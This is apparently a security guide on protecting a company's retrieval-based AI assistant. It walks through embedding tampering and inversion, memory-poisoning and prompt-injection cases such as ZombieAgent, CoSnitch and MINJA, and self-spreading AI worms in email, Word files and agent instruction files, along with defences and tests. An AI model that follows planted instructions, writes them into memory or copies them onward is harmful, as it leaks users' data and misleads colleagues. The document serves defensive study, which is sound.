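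The simplest fix is to discard the supplied embeddings and recompute them. This took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on a Raspberry Pi. On a laptop CPU, MiniLM took 277 seconds for the 57,638 financial documents. At that rate, MiniLM would embed 200,000 short chunks in about 16 minutes, while the larger BGE-M3 model would need nearly 11 hours.

For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose a check of the stored codes:

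1. The checking program recomputes the embedding and compresses it in the same way as the index.
2. It compares the two sets of codes, which should be identical.
3. Where its own value lies almost on the boundary between two codes, it accepts either.
4. It replaces the stored codes with its own.

The check caught all 60 altered embeddings and accepted every unaltered one on three types of computer. Replacing the codes without comparing them would repair the search equally well, but would not reveal that a writer had tampered with the index. The method requires a trustworthy copy of the embedding model and compression settings, and it does not protect the links between embeddings that a graph search such as HNSW follows. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, though they have published their code and data.

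Tarnbrook should continue to compute its own embeddings. If it buys a collection of employment law for its assistant, it should take only the text. To detect an intruder in the embedding step, it can have a separate program recompute a sample of the embeddings each night. As long as the permission lists are correct, a false embedding can change which permitted documents a person sees but cannot expose any others.

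### A copy of the embeddings is a copy of the documents

Several methods can turn embeddings back into text, but a company may guard embeddings less carefully than text because they look like meaningless numbers. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) re-examines one such method, vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. Vec2text starts with a guess at the text, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding and uses its difference from the stolen embedding to improve the guess.

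Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to newer models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They tested 800 health-related instructions and 800 general ones, all between 60 and 80 characters long. From that model's embeddings, vec2text recovered 47 per cent of the health-related instructions and 25 per cent of the general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and spaces. A chunk of a few hundred words is probably much harder to recover exactly, but an attacker may need only a name and a diagnosis.

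Vec2text needs a specially trained model, but later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares them. Zero2Text, from the same year, has an ordinary language model propose sentences and scores them against the stolen embedding. The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model, which anyone can do if the model is sold to the public.

One proposed defence, multiplying every embedding by a secret number, is weak. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that an attacker can undo this by scaling each embedding to a standard length. For example, multiplying (4, 3) by 7 gives (28, 21), which points in the same direction. Adding random noise makes reconstruction harder, but too much noise would make the search less accurate.

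At Tarnbrook, a thief who copied the whole index would not need these methods to reconstruct the text, since the index stores each chunk's text beside its embedding. Reconstruction matters when a company separates the two, for example by keeping the text on its own servers and renting an outside database for the embeddings. It also matters for backups and for tools that analyse embeddings. Anyone who uses these should have permission to read the documents from which the embeddings were made.

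### Access control by transforming embeddings

Some researchers have tried to make embeddings safe to store with an outside supplier by giving each group of documents with the same access rules its own secret transformation, such as a rotation. A trusted server rotates the group's embeddings before storing them, and applies the same rotation to the embedding of an authorised user's question. The angles between the question and those documents stay the same, so the search works. Embeddings from other groups have different rotations, so they no longer resemble the question's embedding.

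Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published mechanisms and a combination of two of them. They divided 3,600 medical documents into nine groups. Without protection, every question returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86 per cent of the retrieved chunks were forbidden. With any of the mechanisms, the search returned no forbidden chunks, and its quality stayed close to that of the original embeddings.

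The transformations did much less to keep the embeddings secret. An attacker who knows some of the texts in a group and obtains their stored embeddings can compute the original embeddings, because the embedding model is public. With two-number embeddings, one pair of original and stored embeddings is enough to work out the transformation. If (4, 3) has become (−3, 4), the secret is a quarter turn, and the attacker can reverse it for every other document. Real embeddings need more pairs. Nouyep and colleagues counted how many pairs it took to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the correct top ten results, with ranges covering three embedding models.

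| Mechanism | Pairs to recover the original embeddings | Pairs to forge a question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (secret rotation with noise) | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Added coordinates, one set per group | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with added coordinates | 200–400 | 500–1,800 |

An attacker forges a question by constructing one that the database will match with the group's documents, without going through the trusted server. Longer embeddings made forgery harder against the mechanisms that use a secret transformation for each group, but did little to protect the originals. The mechanism with added coordinates is especially weak because all groups share one rotation. A user can learn that rotation from pairs in his own group, and then needs only one pair from the group he is attacking.

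Even the database supplier, which has no pairs, could sort the stored embeddings into their nine groups almost perfectly, because documents in a group share the same transformation and their embeddings cluster together. The supplier could then see how many documents each group contains and might guess which group belongs to HR.

The attacks on the transformations assume that someone has already obtained hundreds of pairs, for example by colluding with the supplier. Nouyep and colleagues present them as a test of what protection remains in that case, not as a break of any commercial product. The assumption may be realistic at Tarnbrook. A customer who has filed 300 tickets knows their text, and would need only a copy of the stored embeddings and a way to match them to his tickets.

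Nouyep and colleagues suggest having a trusted server authenticate each question before it reaches the database. They also suggest changing the secret transformation regularly to limit how many pairs an attacker can collect. A company that adopts such a system must still restrict who can query or copy the database. Anyone who can download the index or restore one of its backups belongs on Tarnbrook's permission map as a reader of every store.

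## Control what the assistant may write back

Once Tarnbrook has confined its indexing pipeline, only the index writer can change the index directly. The assistant can still add text indirectly by editing a wiki page or sending an email, which a connector then copies like any other document. This is called write-back, and it can let a successful injection persist or spread.

Suppose a stranger emails an HR employee about parental leave and hides an instruction in the email for the model to copy into anything it writes. She asks the assistant to summarise her mail on the subject and save the summary on the wiki, and the summary includes the instruction. Previously, only her sessions could retrieve the instruction, and its recorded author was a stranger. Now 500 people's sessions can retrieve it, and the wiki names her as the author. Since Tarnbrook trusts text that employees wrote while logged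 in, its labels would mark the copy as trusted. Deleting the stranger's email would not remove the copy.

### Five routes back into a prompt

| Route | What the assistant stores | Sessions that can retrieve it later |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | notes about a user or about past tasks | that user's, or everyone's if users share the memory |
| Saved summary | a digest on a wiki page or in a ticket | those of 500 staff or 40 support staff |
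| Generated file | a report or letter that draws on other documents | those of anyone who receives the file or can open its folder |
| Sent message | an email or a reply | each recipient's, including recipients at other companies |
| Notes between AI agents | findings or tasks for another program | those of every AI agent that reads the notes |

*AdMem* (2026), which presents an AI agent that learns from its own past tasks, explains why this suits an attacker. The attacker has to succeed only once, because the stored entry returns in later tasks. The attack also doesn't require anyone to trust an outside document, because the agent writes the entry itself from text it came across. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, adds that filtering the current prompt cannot undo an earlier write.

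### Instructions that stay in one user's memory

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes an attack that begins when a user shares an attacker's file with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules in its memory. Under the first, it opens a particular email from the attacker before it answers any message and does what the email asks. Under the second, it saves any sensitive information the user mentions. Both rules stay in force when the user starts a new chat.

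OpenAI had anticipated part of this attack by preventing ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already drawn on Gmail or another connected service. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and the connected service afterwards, and a shared file could change the memory because the restriction did not cover files. Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate for an improved version of the attack, but does not name the model or give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware reported it.

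According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix restricts which links from emails ChatGPT will open. This blocks one way to leak data, but would not by itself prevent a file from writing to memory, which can cause harm even if no data leaks. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice.

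Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. When the victim asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions, Copilot saves the attacker's text to its memory and displays a normal summary. The entry never expires and survives changed passwords, ended sessions and a newly enrolled device, so a company's usual response to a break-in would not remove it. In one example, the planted text made Copilot treat a known software flaw as harmless.

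Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis gives no success rate and knows of no real attack that used the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers without publishing how the fix works. Customers therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft restricted memory writes in general or blocked only this method.

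Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, had a related weakness. Embrace The Red, which demonstrated the shared Word document attack described earlier, also hijacked the assistant's long-term memory and combined this with data theft to create a lasting back door.

Memory attacks have also moved beyond research. Microsoft (2026) has observed "numerous real-world attempts" to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. To win customers, the attacker publishes a link or button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, such as one to remember a certain cloud supplier as the best choice for business. Microsoft reported only attempts, not successes.

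### One user poisons a memory that everybody shares

Some assistants keep a record of each task, including the user's question and the model's reasoning. When a new question arrives, the model receives the most similar records as examples. Sharing the records among all users gives the model more examples, but it also lets any user put text into other users' prompts.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that poisons an assistant's memory using only ordinary questions. One target was an assistant that looks up hospital records. The attacker wants a question about patient A to retrieve patient B's data.

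1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The assistant accepts the claim, starts its reasoning with it and looks up B. The memory keeps the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. Each time, the assistant finds the earlier records and imitates their reasoning.
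4. Eventually the attacker asks a normal question with no claim, and the assistant still looks up B. The memory now holds an innocent question with false reasoning.
5. When a doctor asks about A, the assistant retrieves this record as an example and looks up B.

The table gives average results. A "stored" attack is one in which the false reasoning entered the memory.

| Assistant's task | Model | Attacks stored | Victims' questions that triggered the false reasoning |
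|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients swapped | GPT-4 | 96% | 57% |
| Hospital records, medicines swapped | GPT-4 | 99% | 90% |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4 | 96% | 77% |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4o | 99% | 99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 69% |

These rates probably overstate the danger to a busy system. The memories started out empty or with four records, and received only 30 to 50 harmless questions alongside the attacker's 10 to 15. In a further test of the attack that swaps patients, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut its success from 69 to 31 per cent, but success stayed above 80 per cent for swapped medicines and products. According to *SMSR* (2026), a separate group also found that poisoned memories have less effect in a store full of genuine ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on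 Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls the original test settings largely idealised, and both models are also old.

Screening the questions worked badly. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attacks that swapped patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. In the shopping test, it caught only 53 of 135 attacks. A prompt written for the hospital attacks caught nearly all of them but none of the other attacks.

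Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant shared such a memory among all 500 employees. A salesperson could try to add false reasoning to it that one colleague's leave record is stored under another's name. He cannot open the HR folder, so his search would find nothing, but the false reasoning could still enter the memory. An HR employee who later asked about that colleague might then receive the wrong record. The read permissions would all be correct, and the fault would be letting a salesperson write to a memory that HR sessions read.

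### From one mailbox to the next

Stored text can also spread between people. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented an email that an assistant copies into its own messages, which they named Morris II after a 1988 internet worm. The email contains text meant to override the model's other instructions, an instruction to reproduce the whole passage, and a harmful task. When the recipient's assistant drafts a reply, it may retrieve the email, follow its instructions and include the passage. The next person's assistant then indexes the reply.

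The researchers built an email assistant on Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave it the mail of 20 Enron employees, with 100 messages each plus the planted one. They counted the attack as successful if the assistant retrieved the planted email, copied its passage exactly and added private data. When the retriever returned 20 emails, the attack succeeded in about 20 per cent of replies and expanded drafts. In a separate test that assumed the planted email had been retrieved, the assistant still copied the passage and added private data more than 90 per cent of the time up to the eleventh mailbox. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 per cent.

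The 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to larger mailboxes. A retriever that returns 20 of 100 emails would include a randomly chosen email a fifth of the time, so the small mailboxes may explain much of the result. The stolen data also goes to the people the victims write to, not to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study proves such a worm is feasible, but is not evidence that one is spreading on public email systems.

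Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that compares a model's output with its input, because a worm has to copy itself from one to the other. It caught every worm in the main test and raised false alarms on 1.5 per cent of harmless cases. If Tarnbrook's assistant drafted 2,000 harmless emails a day, that rate would produce 30 false alarms a day. The detector may also miss a passage that the model rewords at each step.

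Later work extended the idea to other routes. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the concept of "prompt infection", in which AI agents pass instructions to one another in their messages. ZombieAgent could also spread, but through the attacker's server. ChatGPT sent the server addresses from the victim's inbox, and the server mailed the same attack to each of them. Blocking the leak of addresses would therefore also have stopped the spread.

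In July 2026 a Norwegian data scientist, Håkon Måløy, published a worm that travels in Word files. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) quotes his explanation of how it works. The attacker hides instructions in a document that somebody later uses as source material. Copilot for Word may then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new file can infect other files even if the original is gone. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that one of the instructions changes figures. The worm can spread even if the assistant has no permission to send anything, because employees pass the files on themselves.

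Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and that two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the exact wording. None of the three accounts gives a success rate.

A worm can also spread through an AI agent's own settings. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can edit the file containing its standing instructions. An infected agent sends messages in a shared chat that lead another agent to add the worm to its own instruction file. The second agent then runs the attacker's task each time it restarts, and passes the worm on in its chats.

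All three stages succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. The worm could try three times, which helped the attacker, since the first attempt succeeded in only 22 per cent of trials with Kimi-K2.5. In a follow-up with Minimax-M2.5, the worm was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 cases. The researchers infected the first agent themselves on a private network, and nobody has seen this worm spread in public.

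### When the spread grows and when it dies out

A rough formula connects these attacks to permissions:

new infections per infected session = recipients × chance of retrieval × chance that the model obeys and copies the text

In an example with invented numbers, an infected session at Tarnbrook sends the planted text to 20 people. For each recipient, there is a 10% chance that a later session retrieves the text, and a model that reads it has a 30% chance of obeying and copying it.

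20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6

Each infected session causes 0.6 new ones on average, those cause 0.36, and the spread dies out after about 2.5 infected sessions in total, counting the first. If the chance of retrieval is 0.2, the result is

20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2

and the spread grows. After ten rounds, there would have been about 32 infected sessions. The growth would slow down only when most recipients already had the text. The table shows how permissions could change the second result.

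| Permission | Factor it changes | Example | New infections per infected session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the assistant may write | recipients | it may reply to one person, not to 20 | 0.06 |
| What a search covers | chance of retrieval | default searches leave out received mail, so the chance falls to 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Whether a session may write after reading untrusted text | chance of copying | the application blocks the write | 0 |

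The risk also depends on how long the text remains. If each session has a 1 per cent chance of retrieving it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent over ten sessions and 20 per cent over 22. Deleting the text after ten sessions could therefore cause the spread to die out instead of growing.

Even if a better model copies the text less often, the text can still spread when enough people receive it. Suppose a new model copies the text with a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.3, and the probability of retrieval is 0.2. An email to 20 people then causes 20 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.12 new infections on average, but a wiki page with 500 readers causes 500 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 3. These probabilities are also not independent, because all employees use the same model and wording that works on it once may work again.

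Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, but combine the last two factors in their measured success rate. Assuming each agent meets five others per round, the rate for Minimax-M2.5 gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections, and the rate for Kimi-K2.5 gives 2. In their simulation, even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every round, 37 to 58 per cent would remain infected. By contrast, OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates the agent, stopped the worm completely. None of the public configurations they examined had the controls that would break the cycle switched on.

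### Limits on what the assistant may store

The safest default is no write-back. The assistant displays its answer, and the application discards the text when the task ends unless the user chooses to save it. Email stays in the drafts folder until the user sends it, and the connectors skip drafts. With this default, users have to click more, and the assistant may do the same work twice. It also doesn't prevent an employee from pasting an answer into the wiki.

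If Tarnbrook wants the assistant to have a memory, each user should have a separate one. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, follows the rule "default private, explicit sharing" and never shares highly sensitive entries automatically. Separate memories prevent a salesperson from teaching false reasoning to HR's assistant, but they also prevent employees from benefiting from one another's past tasks. An attacker could still take over somebody's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but each stolen account would give him one memory instead of 500. Separation does not stop ZombieAgent or CoSnitch, attacks in which the victim's own assistant writes the entry.

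To guard against those attacks, the application should not let a session write once it has read untrusted text. It should apply the integrity rule to memory entries as it does to any other action with consequences. ZombieAgent shows that the rule must cover every source of outside text, including shared files. The rule must also last for the whole session, because Embrace The Red used a technique that, according to daily.dev's summary, plants instructions for later execution. The drawback is that an HR employee who has opened a stranger's email must start a new session before the assistant can save anything, and a support agent could never save an automatic summary of a customer's ticket.

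Inherited labels allow some of that work. The application gives stored output the strictest combination of the labels in the prompt, and the labels stay attached when a later session retrieves it. In the opening example, the summary on the wiki would remain untrusted. If it drew on mail that only the HR employee may read, the application would not save it there. This requires extra storage and checks, and summaries based on many sources may have hardly any permitted readers.

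The program that performs the write has to supply the label, because the text may no longer show where it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that summarising can remove the suspicious wording of an injection but keep its effect. After the model Qwen2.5-14B condensed outside text into memories, attacks succeeded in 93 per cent of constructed cases. In a separate set of cases, based on records of agents at work, attacks still succeeded in 52 per cent despite a content filter. When the platform kept the labels, memories derived from outside text could not by themselves authorise any of the high-risk actions tested.

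*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) likewise assigns each entry's origin from the channel through which it arrived, never from its content. One of its four origins is the agent itself, which a careless developer could misuse. If Tarnbrook labelled every summary "written by the assistant" and trusted the assistant, a stranger's instruction would become trusted once the assistant had summarised it. An intruder in the memory store could also change the labels, so *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed entry that records the user's request and the tool call behind it. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps such labels attached across sessions and could run underneath FIDES, which checks them when the model plans its actions.

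The application should act on the label itself, by blocking the action or leaving the entry out of the prompt, because showing the label to the model is not enough. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested AI agents that choose between software packages, where one package's description makes a false claim about its rival. Even when the prompt presented each description as its publisher's own statement, the agent chose the attacker's package in 72 of 72 cases. The strongest version of this labelling cut the rate to 4 per cent, but it disturbed honest choices more than removing the claim did.

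A person can also approve each entry before the application stores it. They have to see the exact text, including any hidden parts, because in CoSnitch the summary on the screen looked normal. The application, not the model, should produce the approval window. The Hacker News describes the Lies-in-the-Loop attack, which forges such confirmation windows in two programming assistants. If each of Tarnbrook's 500 employees approved two entries a day at ten seconds each, the approvals would take nearly three hours of working time a day in total.

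*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents an attack that works through several stored experiences, each harmless by itself. A person who approves entries one at a time could accept all of them. The approval window could show related entries side by side, though the reviewer would then have more to read.

Every memory entry should have an expiry date. A preference might last a year and task notes a week. Users then have to repeat some information, and a project that pauses for a month loses its notes. Expiry limits how long planted text can influence the assistant, but it does not prevent the first use. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison a memory immediately before the victim asks a question.

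### What an assistant loses without memory

People do not want to explain their job to an assistant every morning, and an AI agent that works for days needs notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) confirms that freely writing to memory and retrieving from it improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

But much of the convenience comes from a few facts the user can enter herself. Tarnbrook could offer a form with fields for her team, language and preferred answer length. The assistant could read the form but not change it, so a web page could not use the assistant to add a rule to it.

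The application can store a pointer to earlier work instead of a summary. If a support agent wants to continue with a ticket tomorrow, the memory needs to hold only the ticket number. The retriever then fetches the current ticket using the agent's current permissions, and the text keeps its original labels. This takes a little longer than reading a saved summary, and the model has to work through the ticket again. For a task that runs over several days, the application can keep a notebook that only that task can read and delete it when the task ends, so a planted instruction could still mislead the model during that task but not during the next one.

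An assistant that learns from experience would lose more under these rules. It might work out from thousands of tickets which repair usually fixes which fault, but nearly all of those lessons would come from customers' text, so it could not save them as trusted. It could still keep them as untrusted notes that inform answers but cannot trigger actions, though a false note could mislead a support agent. For the faults that matter most, an employee could check the proposed lesson against the tickets and add it to the wiki page of known faults. This takes staff time, but colleagues can then ask that employee how she knows the repair works.

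## Test the limits, revoke access and clean a poisoned index

Tarnbrook now has searches that respect each user's permissions, tools that stop working once untrusted text enters the prompt, and rules about what the assistant may store. A programmer could undo any of these with one careless change, and the assistant would keep answering questions as before. The company therefore needs tests that show whether the limits still work, and a plan for when one fails.

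### Tests that do not rely on the model

When a tester asks for a colleague's salary and the model refuses, the retriever may have found nothing, or it may have put the salary in the prompt and the model didn't repeat it. The tester can only tell which by inspecting the prompt. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, distinguishes retrieving a restricted document from disclosing it in the answer. Tarnbrook should count a forbidden chunk in the prompt as a failure even if the answer doesn't reveal it, because an instruction planted in the same session could still extract it.

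To test read permissions, Tarnbrook can file an HR note that describes an invented employee and contains a random code found nowhere else. A test user with a salesperson's permissions asks for the note by its title, and a program searches the model's prompt for the code. Other documents with codes go into a colleague's mailbox, the ticket queue and a folder that inherits its permissions. One should reach the index without a permission list, to check that the retriever withholds it.

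A test user from HR has to ask the same question and find the note. Otherwise, a result without the note may only mean that it ranks too low. In *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), one of 40 test records entered the index but ranked 12th, and the test missed it because it counted only the first ten results.

To test actions, the tester plants a harmless instruction in each store, emailing the mailboxes from an outside address and submitting tickets as a customer. The instruction might be to load an image from Tarnbrook's own test server or save a test word to memory. If nothing happens, the model may have ignored the instruction that time, so the tester should also replace the model with a short program that follows every instruction in the prompt and tries every tool. A hijacked model could do anything this program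 can, so any action the program completes that is not in the permission map is a failure.

David C's strict rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, so a stranger's email should trigger nothing. Tarnbrook allows exceptions, such as letting the assistant answer a question using both the email and an internal page. The company should list each exception and the reason for it, so that a tester can tell an accepted risk from a fault.

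The pipeline's own permissions need neither a model nor a question. A program logs in with each set of credentials and tries what the other systems should refuse:

| Credentials | Attempts that must fail |
|---|---|
| Wiki connector | read mail, tickets or HR files; edit a wiki page; submit a chunk as if it came from the HR folder |
| Parser | open a second file; connect to any network address |
| Embedding step | read the index; connect to anything except the embedding service |
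| Index writer | search the index; open a source store |
| Retriever | search without a user's login; change an entry |

The list is short enough to try in full after every software update. *AuthorityLens* (2026) contains ready-made test cases that also check for side effects. In one, the tester removes a user's only permission to query a collection, confirms that a new query finds nothing, and checks that other users' permissions and the index contents have not changed. Without the last check, a retriever that returned nothing to anyone would pass.

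A test can also pass because the permissions themselves are wrong. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts worry about how much Copilot's users already have permission to see. Testers should write down who ought to see each marked document before they look at its permission list. This would reveal an HR folder opened to all staff, but would miss an individual salary file shared by mistake.

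### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose each test is independent and fails with probability p. The chance that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples above 30. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If Tarnbrook's staff ask 2,000 questions a day, that rate would put forbidden text into 20 prompts daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 tests, which is practical because a test of the retriever can stop before the application calls the model.

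The bound applies only to the kinds of case that the tests sampled. If Tarnbrook picked 300 pairs of a user and a forbidden document at random, only about ten would involve an HR file, because most of its documents are emails. Even if all ten pass, the failure rate for the HR folder could be as high as 26 per cent, so that folder needs its own 300 tests. Repeating one question 300 times would add almost no information, because the filter would make the same decision each time.

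A test can also find no leaks in a system that occasionally leaks. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated faults in permission filters over 1,000 queries. Filtering in application code leaked in 0.2 per cent of them, while row-level filtering in PostgreSQL never leaked. But zero leaks in 1,000 queries is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and a system with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would have a 14 per cent chance of showing none.

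### Attackers who adapt

Random tests are weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who searches for a case that fails. If a fault affects one question in 10,000, a set of 300 random tests has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker who tries 30,000 random questions has a 95 per cent chance, and can then reuse the question that worked.

Defences that depend on a model's judgement have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The strongest stopped most attacks from a fixed list, but attacks tailored to the defence succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time.

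*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a program that rewrote its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in application code, which examined answers before delivery, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n formula, which would give a bound of 0.02 per cent, does not apply here because each attack built on earlier ones and another attacker might search differently. Checking for a password is also probably easier than checking for a medical note, which a model can reword.

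A failed search for attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method against planted instructions and tests it with an attack-writing tool. In most runs the tool never received any sign of success to learn from, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of robustness. Xu and colleagues found that few defences for retrieval systems have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys.

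Rewording a question does not change who is logged in, so an adaptive attacker has to find a route that bypasses the permission filter. Tarnbrook should give its testers the source code and ask them to find any function that can reach the index without a user's ID.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, a fault meant that Copilot Chat was picking up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders and could summarise them for the user. A labelled test email in either folder would have revealed the fault, which customers reported on 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service notice of 3 February, which attributes the fault to a "code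 issue".

According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault but was still monitoring its progress on 19 February. Microsoft later said it had deployed an update worldwide for enterprise customers. It also said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. A notice about the fault appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report in which the NHS said that only the people who wrote the affected emails could see them and that no patient data had been exposed.

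According to Microsoft, the users' read permissions worked but the extra limit on the assistant failed. A planted instruction could therefore have made the assistant use the labelled emails. None of these reports describes such an attack, though Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether any data had left the affected organisations.

Office365ITPros considers the Sent Items folder an easy place to test, and tested it after the fix arrived. When asked about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. A customer who sees only this reply cannot tell whether the application withheld the email from the model or the model received it and did not reveal the contents. Companies that buy an assistant should ask the supplier for a log of what enters each prompt.

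### Four hours to withdraw access

Copied permissions go out of date between the connector's runs. Suppose Tarnbrook's HR connector runs every four hours. An HR employee moves to sales, and an administrator removes her from the HR folder at 12:05, just after the 12:00 run. She can no longer open the folder, but the assistant will still quote from it to her until the next run at 16:00.

If such changes happen at random times, the delay averages two hours and can reach four, plus the time the run takes. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. With a check for changes every two seconds, a new record took 0.9 seconds on average to enter the index, and 2.0 at most. A failed run adds another four hours, so the employee could keep her access until 20:00.

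Microsoft suggests running the connector more often for sensitive documents, having SharePoint notify the connector of permission changes, and telling everyone concerned how long changes take to apply. Tarnbrook could also check permissions at the source. The index would first filter documents by its copied permission lists. Before building the prompt, the application would then check in the HR system whether the user may still open each of the ten documents found.

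| Method | Time until a withdrawal takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy permissions every four hours | two hours on average, about four at most | a failed run adds four hours |
| Copy them when the source store sends a notice | probably seconds | a lost notice leaves the old permission in place until the next full run |
| Check the source for every question | from the next question | up to ten extra checks, and no answer if the source is down |
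| Check the source and reuse each decision for five minutes | five minutes at most | fewer checks, but a short period of stale access |

The live check rarely leaves the user short of results, because filtering by the copied lists has already removed most forbidden chunks. But the check cannot add results, so an employee who has just gained access still has to wait for the connector to update the lists.

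A live check also fails if it relies on old information about the user. Many applications read a person's groups from a login token, and a token issued at 9:00 may still list the employee as HR in the afternoon. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) describes every token as a cached copy of an earlier permission. It warns against making revocation wait until every program has dropped its old tokens, because one offline program can stall the process or leave the old access working. Short-lived tokens avoid this, but users' programs must renew them more often.

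The same problem arises when an application reuses earlier decisions. *ARACDE* (2026) adds external permission checks to existing databases. Its PostgreSQL version records the time of the latest policy change and ignores every stored decision older than that, so a single policy change invalidates them all.

During long tasks, the application has to check permissions again when it acts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a permission can change even between a check and the write that follows, unless the system performs both as one indivisible step. A gap of a few milliseconds hardly matters when an employee reads a leave policy, but a longer gap matters more when an agent checks a permission on Monday and edits a file on Wednesday.

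Tarnbrook can keep the four-hour copy for the wiki, which all staff may read, and use live checks for the HR folder. When somebody leaves HR, the administrator should also end that person's open sessions, since documents retrieved earlier may still be in the prompt.

### Copies that outlive the document

Deleting a document at its source removes only the original. In the 2024 experiments on Copilot, the index kept a deleted file in use for up to three minutes, but other copies can last much longer:

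| Copy | Why it survives | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | the application reuses it without searching again | record its source chunks and delete it with them |
| Summary or graph entry | it has its own text and embedding | delete it and generate a new one from the remaining documents |
| Memory or open conversation | the assistant can read it without using the index | delete entries based on the document and end the session |
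| Backup | the company keeps it for emergencies | repeat all later deletions whenever somebody restores it |

A change in permissions must also apply to these copies. If HR revokes one of its staff members' access to a document, she should also lose access to a summary of it made for her last week. This works only if each copy stores the identifiers of the chunks it was made from, so that a program can look up their current permissions.

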